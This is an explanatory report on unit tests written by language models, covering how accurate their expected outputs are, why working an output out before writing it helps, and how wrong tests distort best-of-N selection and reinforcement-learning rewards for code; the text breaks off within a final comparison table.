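# Unit tests written by language models: working out the expected output first, and what wrong outputs do to code rewards

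## What is a generated unit test, and how is it used as a reward?

A unit test checks one small piece of software, such as a single function, by running it on a chosen input and comparing the output with the expected output. Programmers have long written these tests by hand, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write them too. Model developers use the results to find bugs and also to score programs by how many tests they pass. They can use that score to choose which of several model-written programs a user receives, or to train a model to be more likely to write high-scoring programs.

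A full test in a working codebase has a setup, an input and an "oracle", the part that checks the resulting behavior (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Test Generation*). Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, call the setup and input together the test prefix. In a test of a function max(a, b), the prefix supplies two numbers and calls the function, and the oracle checks the returned value. Self-contained coding problems, like those in programming contests and beginners' exercises, need almost no setup. Their tests are test cases, each of which pairs an input with the expected output, the output that a correct program should return.

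### One function, four test cases

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses a function called isLeapYear as its running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The function should therefore return True for 2024 and 2000, and False for 1900.

Suppose a model has written three programs for this problem, and one is correct. Program A omits the exception for centuries, so it returns True for every year divisible by 4. Program B includes that exception but omits the rule for years divisible by 400, so it returns False for 2000.

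| Test case | Correct program | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 → True | pass | pass | pass |
| 1900 → False | pass | fail | pass |
| 2000 → True | pass | pass | fail |
| 1900 → True (wrong) | fail | pass | fail |

The first test case is correct but useless here, since all three programs pass it. The second is a revealing test for program A, because A returns the wrong output on its input. It is not revealing for B, but the third test is. Whether a test is revealing therefore depends on the faulty program, but its expected output is right or wrong regardless of which program is tested. The last row pairs a well-chosen input with a wrong expected output, so the correct program fails and a faulty one passes.

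Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, show the same three types of test for a harder problem: one incorrect, one correct but "naive", and one correct and demanding. They add that even the demanding test was much easier to write than a full solution, which is a large part of the appeal of having models write tests.

### Where the expected output comes from

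Researchers mostly check an expected output against a reference solution, a program they take to be correct. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a test with input I and expected output O sound when the reference solution, run on I, returns O. A generator's output accuracy is then the share of its tests that are sound.

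The definition is convenient but slightly rough, because reference solutions can have bugs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, are wrong. Some problems also have several right answers. Liang and colleagues give the example of sorting objects that share the same key, where a test that accepts only one order among them rejects valid programs if the problem never asked for that order. An input can also break the problem's own rules. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for an ordering of a graph without cycles. If the test supplies a graph with a cycle, no ordering exists, so no expected output could be right.

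Generated tests run into an older difficulty that software engineers call the oracle problem. Running a program is easy, but checking its result requires an oracle, a source for what the program should have returned. In Mughal and Bilal's example, the oracle must get the fact that 1900 is not a leap year "from somewhere". For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

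When a model writes a test case, there are three ways to get the expected output. The first is for the model to write it immediately after reading the problem statement, such as "1900 → False" for a leap-year problem. The second is for the model to work through the input first (1900 is divisible by 4 and by 100 but not by 400, so it is not a leap year) and then write False. The third is to run a program on the input and record what it returns. CodeContests+, a dataset of competition problems, uses the third method. A model writes a program that generates the inputs, and a known correct solution produces the outputs. This also allows tests with inputs too large for a model to write out, such as a graph with a million vertices.

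Mughal and Bilal's review sorts oracles by their "source of authority", meaning what one would cite to defend a verdict. On this view, direct emission and derivation first have the same authority, the problem statement, and differ only in whether the model works out the output from it. When the expected output comes from running a program, the program is the authority. Independence makes it better evidence, so a program that another person developed separately is better than a consensus among several that the same model wrote, because those can share a misreading of the problem. All three methods can produce a wrong output. Chu and colleagues' survey of 178 publications lists invalid assertions among the persistent defects of model-written tests, along with tests that do not run.

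### From tests to a score

Running several programs against several tests produces a table of passes and failures like the one above. Model developers use such tables in two ways.

The simpler is best-of-N selection. A model samples N candidate programs for one problem, and the system keeps the one that passes the most tests. No model learns anything; the extra effort goes into the single answer at hand. CodeT is an early system that selects programs with the help of generated tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues generate 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, while *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) goes up to 200 programs and 100 tests. In the leap-year example the first three tests give the correct program three passes and programs A and B two each, so selection works. Replace 1900 → False with 1900 → True and program A wins with three passes against two for the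 correct program. (A yes-or-no function is an unkind case, since any wrong expected output is bound to match what some faulty program returns.)

The gains can be large when the tests are good enough. Xu and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters that solved 28.56% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, on a single try. When they used the model's own tests to choose among 32 samples, that rose to 43.01%. A weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a different set of problems, improved only from 5.63% to 5.78%. A stronger model writes better tests, but it also has more correct programs among its samples, so the tests alone don't explain the difference.

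Reinforcement learning uses the same table to change the model itself. The model samples a group of programs, each program receives a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the programs with higher rewards more probable and the others less probable. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) judge running the code to be the most faithful reward signal available for code generation wherever a compiler or unit tests can supply feedback.

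Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network, typically of similar size to the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. Each program gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

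If the three leap-year programs are run on the first three tests, with a reward of 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is one third and their standard deviation is about 0.47. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct program an advantage of about 1.41 and the two faulty ones about −0.71 each. Training then makes the model more likely to write the correct program and less likely to write the faulty ones. Real groups are larger; DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question.

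GRPO compares each program's reward only with the others in its group. If every program in the group earns the same reward, high or low, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checking is correct, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. A pass-rate reward gives the fraction of tests passed, such as 0.9 for nine out of ten. On a hard problem where no sampled program passes every test, the all-or-nothing reward gives them all 0, while the pass-rate reward still scores programs that pass most tests above those that pass few.

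Pass rates were not clearly better than all-or-nothing rewards when Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models with each reward, keeping everything else fixed. Pass rates made the signal denser, but after GRPO training the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B model solved 40.9% of test problems on the first try with pass-rate rewards and 40.6% with all-or-nothing ones. Qwen3-4B did worse with pass rates, at 44.2% against 46.4%. The researchers explain these results by arguing that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, because a crude brute-force program can pass many tests while a sound one with a small mistake can fail most of them.

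However, Li and colleagues trained on the tests that came with two benchmarks, so their result is about sparse rewards rather than wrong tests. If one expected output in ten is wrong, a correct program loses the entire all-or-nothing reward but only a tenth of a pass-rate reward. With this in mind, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a compromise in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. They give the full reward for passing every test, a tenth of the pass rate for passing some, and a small penalty for passing none.

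### When the score is wrong

Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle", where a verifier is the program that assigns these rewards. Its tests can reject a correct program, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. (Software testers often use "false positive" for a false alarm, which is nearly the reverse.) The false negative rate is the share of correct programs that get no reward, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that get one.

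False positives mostly come from thin test suites. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) give an example from HumanEval. The problem asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. It passed every original test but failed on a new input. When Liu and colleagues expanded the benchmark's tests eighty-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many tries each model had. False positives were more common in some training data. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that extra tests and stricter filtering cut the false positive rate in its dataset from 62% to 4%.

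Wrong expected outputs are the more direct cause of false negatives, and people write them too. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reprints a handcrafted test from the MBPP benchmark that expects a function called empty_dit to return True for a list whose first item is not empty. Wang, Liu and colleagues recall that a problem at the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest had an incorrect test case because the problem setter made a mistake. They also point out that incorrect tests can cause false negatives and false positives at once. For example, if 1900 → True replaces the right test in the leap-year suite, the correct program loses its reward and program A gets one.

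*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a program is correct on every input. This is true even when every expected output in the suite is right.

### Why generate tests at all

Zhang and colleagues judge that human experts still write the most accurate tests, but that these tests are too expensive for large-scale training data. According to surveys that Chu and colleagues cite, writing unit tests takes more than 15% of development time. Human-written test suites tend to be small. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per problem, and at least one problem has only one test. Contest websites have much better suites but, as Wang, Liu and colleagues explain, do not publish them, so anyone who collects problems from those sites gets the statements and often some solutions, but must find the tests elsewhere.

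Laboratories already generate tests for problems that lack them. *Magistral* (2025), on a family of reasoning models from the company Mistral, describes collecting contest problems with solutions and tests "when available" and generating more tests where they were missing. The team ran every solution on every test and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. Where the solutions agreed with one another but not with the test, the team replaced the expected output with the solutions' most common answer.

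That repair requires running solutions, which are scarcer than problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues call collecting them costly and labor-intensive. Xu and colleagues, who needed a working solution and adequate tests for every training problem, kept 6,318 of the 25,433 problems in TACO, a public dataset. *B4* (Chen, 2024) addresses the harder case in which the candidate programs and the tests are both only plausible, so neither can be used to confirm the other. For a problem with no trusted solution, the expected output has to come from programs of uncertain quality or from the model's own reading of the problem statement.

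## Why work out the expected output before writing it?

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word it writes, so if it writes a test's expected output without working it out first, that output is often a guess. The finished test case may look the same either way.

### How much one token can compute

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, a model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, and a longer prompt adds text to process but no layers. To carry out more steps in sequence than one pass allows, the model has to write a token and use it as input to the next pass.

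With direct emission, the token after "Output:" begins the answer, so the model has to compute that token in one pass. With derivation first, the model might write "2 + 3 + 4 = 9" before the answer, and it can then read the 9 in every later pass instead of computing it again. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such a "scratchpad" as a working memory that stores earlier results for later steps to reuse.

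He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that the limit holds however a model was trained. For some tasks, no fixed number of passes can give the right answer on all long inputs. They call the best achievable accuracy the task's ceiling. A model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling if its written reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on the reasoning, such as filler.

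The researchers tested this on small models with a task much like following an object through a series of rotations, where the object can end up in any of 60 orientations. Models that wrote down the result after every rotation solved sequences of up to 128 steps without error. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results also did no better than guessing, so a derivation that skips steps can be no more useful than having none.

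A model can sometimes work out the expected output without writing notes first, though. In the same experiments, two-layer models without notes could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Large models have many more layers. Deciding whether 1900 was a leap year takes two or three divisions, and a large model may also have seen the answer many times in training.

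An explanation written after the expected output comes too late to help, because the model does not go back and change earlier tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested this directly and found that models that reasoned after answering did about as well as with no reasoning. Extra tokens without any content did not help either, so the benefit came from both the content of the steps and their position before the answer.

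Putting the reasoning first does not guarantee that the answer depends on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) discusses "post-hoc" reasoning, which a model produces after the conclusion is already settled. One way to detect it is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. He and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model, on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest. With the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning, the model solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems. Those figures closely follow how often the remaining part already contained the answer, so on these problems the model really was using what it wrote. Removing the reasoning entirely cost four open models between 52 and 82 percentage points on AIME and another mathematics benchmark. (Their developers had trained them to reason at length, so a model trained to answer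 directly might lose less.)

### A prompt for writing tests

In CURE, Wang, Yang and colleagues train one model to write both programs and tests, and they print the full prompt they use to get the test cases. They ask the model for a new test example "instead of providing the final script", which keeps it from working on a complete solution. They also tell it that a good example must be completely accurate and have "enough discriminative power to distinguish correct code from incorrect code". The instructions that follow are mostly about accuracy.

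The model should first design "an input you can reliably handle". Without this advice, it might choose an input whose output it can't calculate. The advice works because hard problems can have easy inputs. Finding the shortest route through a large road network takes a clever algorithm, but anyone can find the shortest route on a map with three roads. For this reason, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *DuET* that researchers should rate the difficulty of predicting an output by the input rather than by the problem.

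Next, the model should compute the output step by step instead of guessing it in a single pass. If the output is still uncertain, the model should revise or redesign the input rather than write down an output that may be wrong. It can switch to an easier input because it is writing the test itself.

The model should do all this before filling in a fixed format with the input, the output and an explanation, so that a program can extract the test automatically. Tests that do not fit the format are lost. Wang and colleagues designed their prompt to limit such failures, but they still lost 9% of the tests from a model with 7 billion parameters and 1% of those from a model with 14 billion.

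Leaving the format until last also keeps the model from filling it in immediately, without reasoning first. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) reports that putting one example in the prompt stopped GPT-4o from reasoning step by step, but encouraged other models to do so. The explanation in Wang and colleagues' format comes after the output, so it may help a reader but cannot improve the output.

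As a side effect, these instructions favor easy inputs. A model that follows them will tend to pick small, ordinary cases and drop those whose expected output is uncertain. For the leap-year function, 2024 is a safer choice than 1900, but only 1900 would expose a missing rule. The instructions also rule out very large inputs, which contest organizers use to catch slow programs. The request for discriminative power favors harder inputs, but the prompt gives no method for achieving it, such as thinking of a likely bug and choosing an input that would trigger it.

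### A worked example

One of the problems in Wang and colleagues' paper asks for the cheapest way to cut a list of numbers into three contiguous parts, where the cost of each part is its first number. The problem statement gives the example [1, 2, 3, 12], for which the answer is 6. A model that they had trained chose [2, 3, 4, 1] as its new input and listed the possible cuts:

| Cut | Cost |
|---|---|
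| [2], [3], [4, 1] | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| [2, 3], [4], [1] | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 |
| [2], [3, 4], [1] | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |

A list of four numbers has three gaps, and two of them must be cut points, so there are only three possibilities and the table covers them all. The expected output is 6. By the time the model writes it, it only has to pick the smallest of three numbers that are already written out.

A model that guessed the output directly could easily get it wrong. In the problem statement's example, the answer happens to be the sum of the first three numbers, and a model that copied this pattern would write 9. That test would fail every correct program and pass any program that just adds the first three numbers.

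With the right output, the test catches a program that adds up the first three numbers, but not one that adds up the three smallest, because that also gives 6. The second program is wrong because the first part always begins with the first number in the list, however large it is. For [5, 1, 2, 3], it would return 6 when the correct answer is 8. The same model's other test for the problem, [4, 1, 5, 2, 6] with an output of 7, also misses this bug. Working through [5, 1, 2, 3] would have been no harder than [2, 3, 4, 1], but choosing it requires thinking of the bug, and a careful derivation does not help with that.

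In another example in the paper, a model changes its input. The problem is to choose courses that do not overlap so as to get the most total "happiness". The model invented three courses, worth 5, 6 and 4, of which a student could take two. The first two were on Monday in different periods, and the third was on Tuesday. The model first assumed that the two Monday courses clashed, so it chose the second and third and got 10. Several paragraphs later it noticed that different periods do not overlap, so the first two courses would give a better total of 11. It kept 10 as the output and made the first course longer, so that the Monday courses did clash and 10 was correct. If it had written the output before reasoning, the test would have been wrong.

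Working out the expected output first takes a lot of text. Before CURE training, the model in this example, Qwen3-4B, wrote an average of 2,419 tokens per test on MBPP's simple problems and 7,309 on contest problems from the website Codeforces, though the test itself often needs only a few dozen.

### Predicting a program's output

Wang and colleagues compared different training methods and rewards, but those comparisons do not isolate the effect of the step-by-step instruction. The closest controlled evidence comes from a slightly different task, predicting what a program will return for a given input. Researchers can grade the prediction exactly by running the program, and they can ask for it with or without written steps while keeping the program and input the same. *CoRE* (2026), for example, uses two prompts that ask the model to complete a statement with the program's output. The second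 also tells the model to execute the program step by step first and gives it examples to follow.

*Show Your Work* (2021), which introduced scratchpads, reports an early version of this experiment. Models that predicted the output directly were right on 11% of short synthetic programs when given a few examples in the prompt, and 20% after further training. Models that first wrote out the program's intermediate states did better in both settings.

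*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, with heavy arithmetic filtered out so that a good programmer could work out each output in about a minute. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it reasoned first. Code Llama 13B, a much weaker model, did not benefit from reasoning first. On many functions, Code Llama 13B, Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 were right when they answered directly but wrong when they reasoned first. GPT-4 did this on few. Working out the output first therefore helps only if the model gets most of the steps right.

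The gaps are larger in recent results. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, used 400 cases from contest solutions, textbook algorithms and one library routine. They ran each program on two inputs, one of which took more steps to process. In one case, the shorter input was a string of 5 characters and the longer one a string of 1,002. The models could not run any code. Three of them answered with their built-in reasoning switched on and off:

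| Model | Shorter input, reasoning off | Shorter input, reasoning on | Longer input, reasoning off | Longer input, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 93.0% | 32.9% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 91.5% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.2% | 82.0% | 13.0% | 44.2% |

Reasoning helped every model on both shorter and longer inputs. The smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained about 70 percentage points on shorter inputs but only 31 on longer ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 45 on each. This supports the advice to choose an input the model can handle, especially for weaker models.

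The figures probably overstate what a few lines of working would add to a test-writing prompt. Built-in reasoning can run for thousands of tokens and include checks and second attempts, and Chen and colleagues note that what it means and how much computing it gets vary by provider. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" meant the provider's minimal setting. Even so, without reasoning, each of these 2026 models got more than half of the shorter inputs wrong.

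### Working from a problem statement instead

A model writing a test has only a description in ordinary language, so it must work out what a correct program would do and then apply that to the input. This differs from predicting what a given program returns, where the model can read the exact rules in the code.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) includes both tasks. In "code execution", the model gets a program and an input. In "test output prediction", it gets the problem statement and an input but no program. The first has 479 samples and the second has 442, from 181 problems on the practice site LeetCode. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.96.

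That correlation makes the evidence from code execution more relevant to test writing, but it compares models with one another, so it does not show that written reasoning helps equally on both tasks. Jain and colleagues tested code execution with and without step-by-step reasoning, but used only one kind of prompt for test output prediction. Their inputs were also the examples from the problem statements, which are meant to be easy for people to follow.

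Han and colleagues come closer to a comparison on the second task. They had models write pseudocode, an informal outline of an algorithm, from the problem statement and then work through it on the given input. For the baseline, the models predicted the output without an outline. In both cases they sampled ten answers and used the most common one. GPT-4 Turbo got 74.1% right with the outline and 74.2% without it. On a smaller, more recent set of problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 66.7% with the outline, but Mistral Large's fell from 59.2% to 46.3%.

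This is a reason not to assume that any written procedure will help. It is weaker evidence against working out the expected output first, because a baseline without an outline may still include some other reasoning. An outline can also be wrong, and following it correctly then gives a wrong output.

Another result from Han and colleagues helps to separate misunderstanding a problem from careless execution. They also had GPT-4 Turbo write actual programs for these problems. Working through pseudocode gave the right output 86.7% of the time when the model's program was correct, but only 53.9% of the time when it was wrong. The model could evidently work out what the first group of problems required, so many of its remaining errors there were probably slips in carrying out the steps. The second group probably includes more misreadings, though its problems may also have been harder in other ways.

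### How derivations fail

Misreading the problem is the most damaging mistake, because the output can be wrong even if every later step is correct. The model in the course example did this when it treated two courses on the same day as overlapping. Models also misread code. Gu and colleagues describe a function that removes a prefix from a piece of text, but the variable called "prefix" holds the text. GPT-4 removed the wrong string, and they suggest that the name misled it.

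A derivation can also skip a case. If the model had stopped after two of the three cuts of [2, 3, 4, 1], it would have written 7, even though its arithmetic was correct. Skipping even one case is especially likely to make the output wrong when it is a minimum, a maximum or a count. The number of cases also grows quickly, from 6 possible cuts for a list of 5 numbers to 4,851 for a list of 100. A model can avoid listing them all by working out that the answer is the first number plus the two smallest of the others, but then it has to get that rule right.

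Models also make mistakes in arithmetic, comparison and copying. One function in Gu and colleagues' benchmark returns "Half Life" only for numbers between 0 and 1,000, but GPT-4 gave that answer for 6,173, even with step-by-step reasoning. In an example from Han and colleagues, the task is to delete as few digits as possible from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The model had a correct procedure but said that the number ended in two zeros, so it concluded that no deletions were needed. The number has only one zero and ends in 47, so it is not divisible by 25. The correct answer is to delete the final 4 and 7, which leaves 22450.

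Models sometimes notice such mistakes, as in the course example, but nothing in the method makes them do so. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out that scratchpads preserve intermediate results without checking the steps between them. Trying again does not always help either, as GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 54 of the 800 output predictions in CRUXEval wrong on all ten attempts.

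Finally, the input may be too large. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37%. In Han and colleagues' experiments, working through pseudocode worked well until a program for the problem would have executed about 100 lines, and then it got worse. Newer models can handle longer computations, but they have limits too. Chen and colleagues tested seven model settings on 30 inputs for a library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, got 6 of 120 predictions right, and the other six settings got none.

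## How accurate are the expected outputs that models write?

Accuracy depends heavily on the problem and the model. In 2024, GPT-4 got about 85% of its expected outputs right on short, simple problems but only 58% on hard ones from the practice site LeetCode. Small open models tested since then have mostly been right 20% to 55% of the time on contest problems. Today's best models are much stronger than these, but we found no comparable figures for them.

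### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, measured how accurate generated tests are, whereas most earlier work had only used such tests to improve code. They gave four models a function's name, arguments and description and asked for a list of assertions, which are lines of Python that each state the expected output for one input.

One function in their paper returns True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A sample assertion expects True for the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0] and a threshold of 1.0. Neighboring numbers in that list are exactly 1.0 apart, not closer, so the correct output is False. The input is useful because it would catch a program that confuses "less than" with "at most", but the wrong expected output makes the test reject correct programs instead.

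Li and Yuan used the 164 problems in HumanEval and 39 hard problems from LeetCode. Some LeetCode problems had a missing or faulty reference solution, so they collected correct ones and checked them on LeetCode's website. They deleted the worked examples from every problem statement, because models sometimes copy these and present them as new tests. After removing duplicates and assertions with syntax errors, they kept up to five tests per problem, or at most 820 for HumanEval and 195 for LeetCode. They counted a test as correct if the reference solution passed it.

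| Model | HumanEval | Hard LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 41.1% | 12.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.6% | 58.0% |

The prompt for these results included one example of good test writing, with five assertions about the median of a list of numbers. The example helped weaker models a good deal. Without it, CodeLlama's accuracy on HumanEval was 51.8%, and GPT-3.5's on LeetCode was 26.7%. Removing it changed GPT-4's accuracy by about a percentage point or less. The example gives each expected output without working it out first, so it encourages models to do the same.

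StarChat scored low partly because it often wrote fewer than five usable tests for a LeetCode problem. Missing tests seem to count as wrong, since the published percentages all match whole numbers of tests out of 820 or 195. This hardly affects GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote enough tests on both sets.

A test failed if the reference solution returned a different output from the expected one, crashed, or took longer than a second. Crashes often meant that the input broke the problem's rules. Different outputs were by far the most common failure. GPT-4's test inputs for the LeetCode problems also exercised 88% of the lines in the reference solutions. Li and Yuan concluded that the main difficulty was computing the right output for an input.

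### TestChain

Li and Yuan built TestChain, which divides the work between two "agents", both the same model but with different prompts. The Designer writes only inputs. The Calculator then takes one input at a time and works out the output using a Python interpreter. It writes a thought and a snippet of code, reads the result, and repeats this until it can write the assertion. After five rounds, a final prompt forces it to answer.

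In one example, the model had to decide whether a list can be sorted by moving its last item to the front any number of times. For the input [3, 1, 2], it first ran a line of code to check whether the list was already sorted. It then ran a loop that tried every shift, and the interpreter printed True. In another example, the model had to decide whether 2/5 times 5/2 is a whole number. It called a function that did not exist, and when the call failed, it checked the result another way. For very easy inputs, such as an empty string, it wrote a single thought and no code.

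TestChain raised GPT-4's accuracy to 90.2% on HumanEval and 71.8% on the LeetCode problems. GPT-3.5 reached 80.9% and 48.7%. To find out which part of the method was responsible, Li and Yuan tested GPT-4 on the LeetCode problems with a version that kept the two agents but removed the interpreter:

| Method | Correct tests, out of at most 195 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs written together | 113 | 58.0% |
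| Outputs written separately, without an interpreter | 120 | 61.5% |
| Outputs written separately, with thoughts and an interpreter | 140 | 71.8% |

Writing the outputs separately produced only seven more correct tests. This difference could easily be due to chance, especially since tests for the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The inputs may also have been slightly simpler, as the share of code lines they reached fell from 88.5% to 83.7%.

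The interpreter version produced another 20 correct tests, but it added both an interpreter and written thoughts to the middle version. The example in the middle version's prompt goes directly from the list [1, 3, 2, 5] to its median, 2.5, while the one in the interpreter version sorts the list, checks that its length is even, and then averages the two middle numbers. Li and Yuan did not test a version with written steps and no interpreter, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the steps. Running code probably accounts for a good part of it, since the loop in the list-shifting example is nearly a full solution and the model only had to copy its result.

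### Small models told to derive the output

CURE's results for models not yet trained to write tests are a better guide to what a model can achieve without an interpreter when the prompt asks it to work out the expected output first. Wang and colleagues used the prompt described in the previous section, and the table gives the accuracy of three of these models. LiveBench is a regularly updated benchmark that includes coding problems, and the CodeContests problems here are relatively easy.

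| Model | MBPP | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 26.5% | 28.6% | 26.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 72.8% | 27.8% | 35.7% | 43.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, with long reasoning | 76.5% | 36.8% | 50.9% | 43.6% | 54.1% |

The two Qwen2.5 models got about four out of five outputs wrong on Codeforces, even when asked for a derivation. Models trained specifically for code did no better there. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder was right 7.2% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter version 22.1%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained to reason at length, was almost three times as accurate on Codeforces as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also belongs to a newer generation of models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

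The format errors from the previous section explain little of this. Excluding the 9% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests that did not fit the format would raise its accuracy only to about 29% on LiveBench and 21% on Codeforces, and the 14-billion-parameter model made almost no such errors.

Qwen3-4B is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues give no rate of format errors for it. Its responses on Codeforces also averaged close to 8,000 tokens, the length at which the researchers cut responses off during training. A similar limit during measurement would have eliminated many of the model's tests, since a response that ends in the middle of a derivation contains no test. However, the model did worst on LiveBench, where its responses averaged only 4,711 tokens, so truncation is unlikely to be the main problem there.

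The LiveBench result is also odd because Qwen3-4B wrote a correct program for 72.5% of those problems on a single try, so it presumably understood them, yet only 36.8% of its tests were correct. The layout of the tests may be one cause. Wang and colleagues converted problems written as Python functions to a plain-text format, in which the list [1, 2, 3] becomes "1 2 3", and a test with the right values in the wrong layout would fail. But they converted every MBPP problem this way too, and the model's test accuracy there was 76.5%, so layout can explain only part of the gap.

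The same comparison gives different results for easy and hard problems. On Codeforces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 5.4% of the problems but wrote correct tests 18.9% of the time, which supports the idea that a small test can be much easier to write than a solution. On MBPP's simple problems, it wrote correct programs 66.3% of the time and correct tests only 35.8% of the time. A model writing a test has to calculate the expected output itself, while a model writing a program has to state the rule once and can leave the calculation to the computer.

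### Contest problems without a derivation

In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared five methods of generating tests on 877 programming contest problems. In the simplest method, the model writes the inputs and outputs directly. They counted a test as valid only if eight correct programs all passed it.

By this standard, between 23% and 42% of the directly written tests were valid, depending on the model, and GPT-4o did best. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5 scored 26.9% with 7 billion parameters, 29.1% with 14 billion and 26.7% with 32 billion. These figures understate how often the expected outputs were right, because a test also counted as invalid if its input broke the problem's rules or made one of the correct programs run out of time.

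Liang, Gan and colleagues, who also wrote the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, separated these two kinds of failure in a later paper, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026). They ran each generated input on several programs that a contest website had accepted, and graded the model's output only when all of those programs finished and agreed. This removes most invalid inputs, so the results measure almost only output accuracy.

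On 114 contest problems, a lightly fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the right output 27.8% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B, with its built-in reasoning switched off, did so 50.1% of the time. On another 142 problems, which Liang and colleagues had already used to develop their method, the models were right 44.2% and 58.9% of the time. Each model had to fit up to three tests into 1,024 tokens and follow a strict format, which left little room to work out the answers. The researchers judged that even the better model was too unreliable to supply rewards for training.

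Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested with both approaches, which allows a rough comparison. When Luo and colleagues had it write tests directly, 26.9% were valid. With the derivation-first prompt, the rate was 26.7% on CodeContests and 18.9% on Codeforces. This is only weak evidence that the derivation was useless, because the problems differ and Luo and colleagues' rule is stricter. Still, if the derivation helped a weak model very much, the gain would be easier to see.

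### Comparing standard and reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they work out expected outputs even if the prompt does not tell them to. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared tests written by reasoning models with tests written by standard ones. For each problem in HumanEval and part of MBPP, they assembled five programs of varying quality, one of them correct. Each model wrote ten tests from the problem statement. As an indirect measure of accuracy, the researchers checked whether the correct program passed the largest share of those tests, and they gave the model partial credit for a tie.

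| Model | Type | HumanEval, best program ranked first | MBPP, best program ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 76.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Standard | 74.9% | 68.8% |
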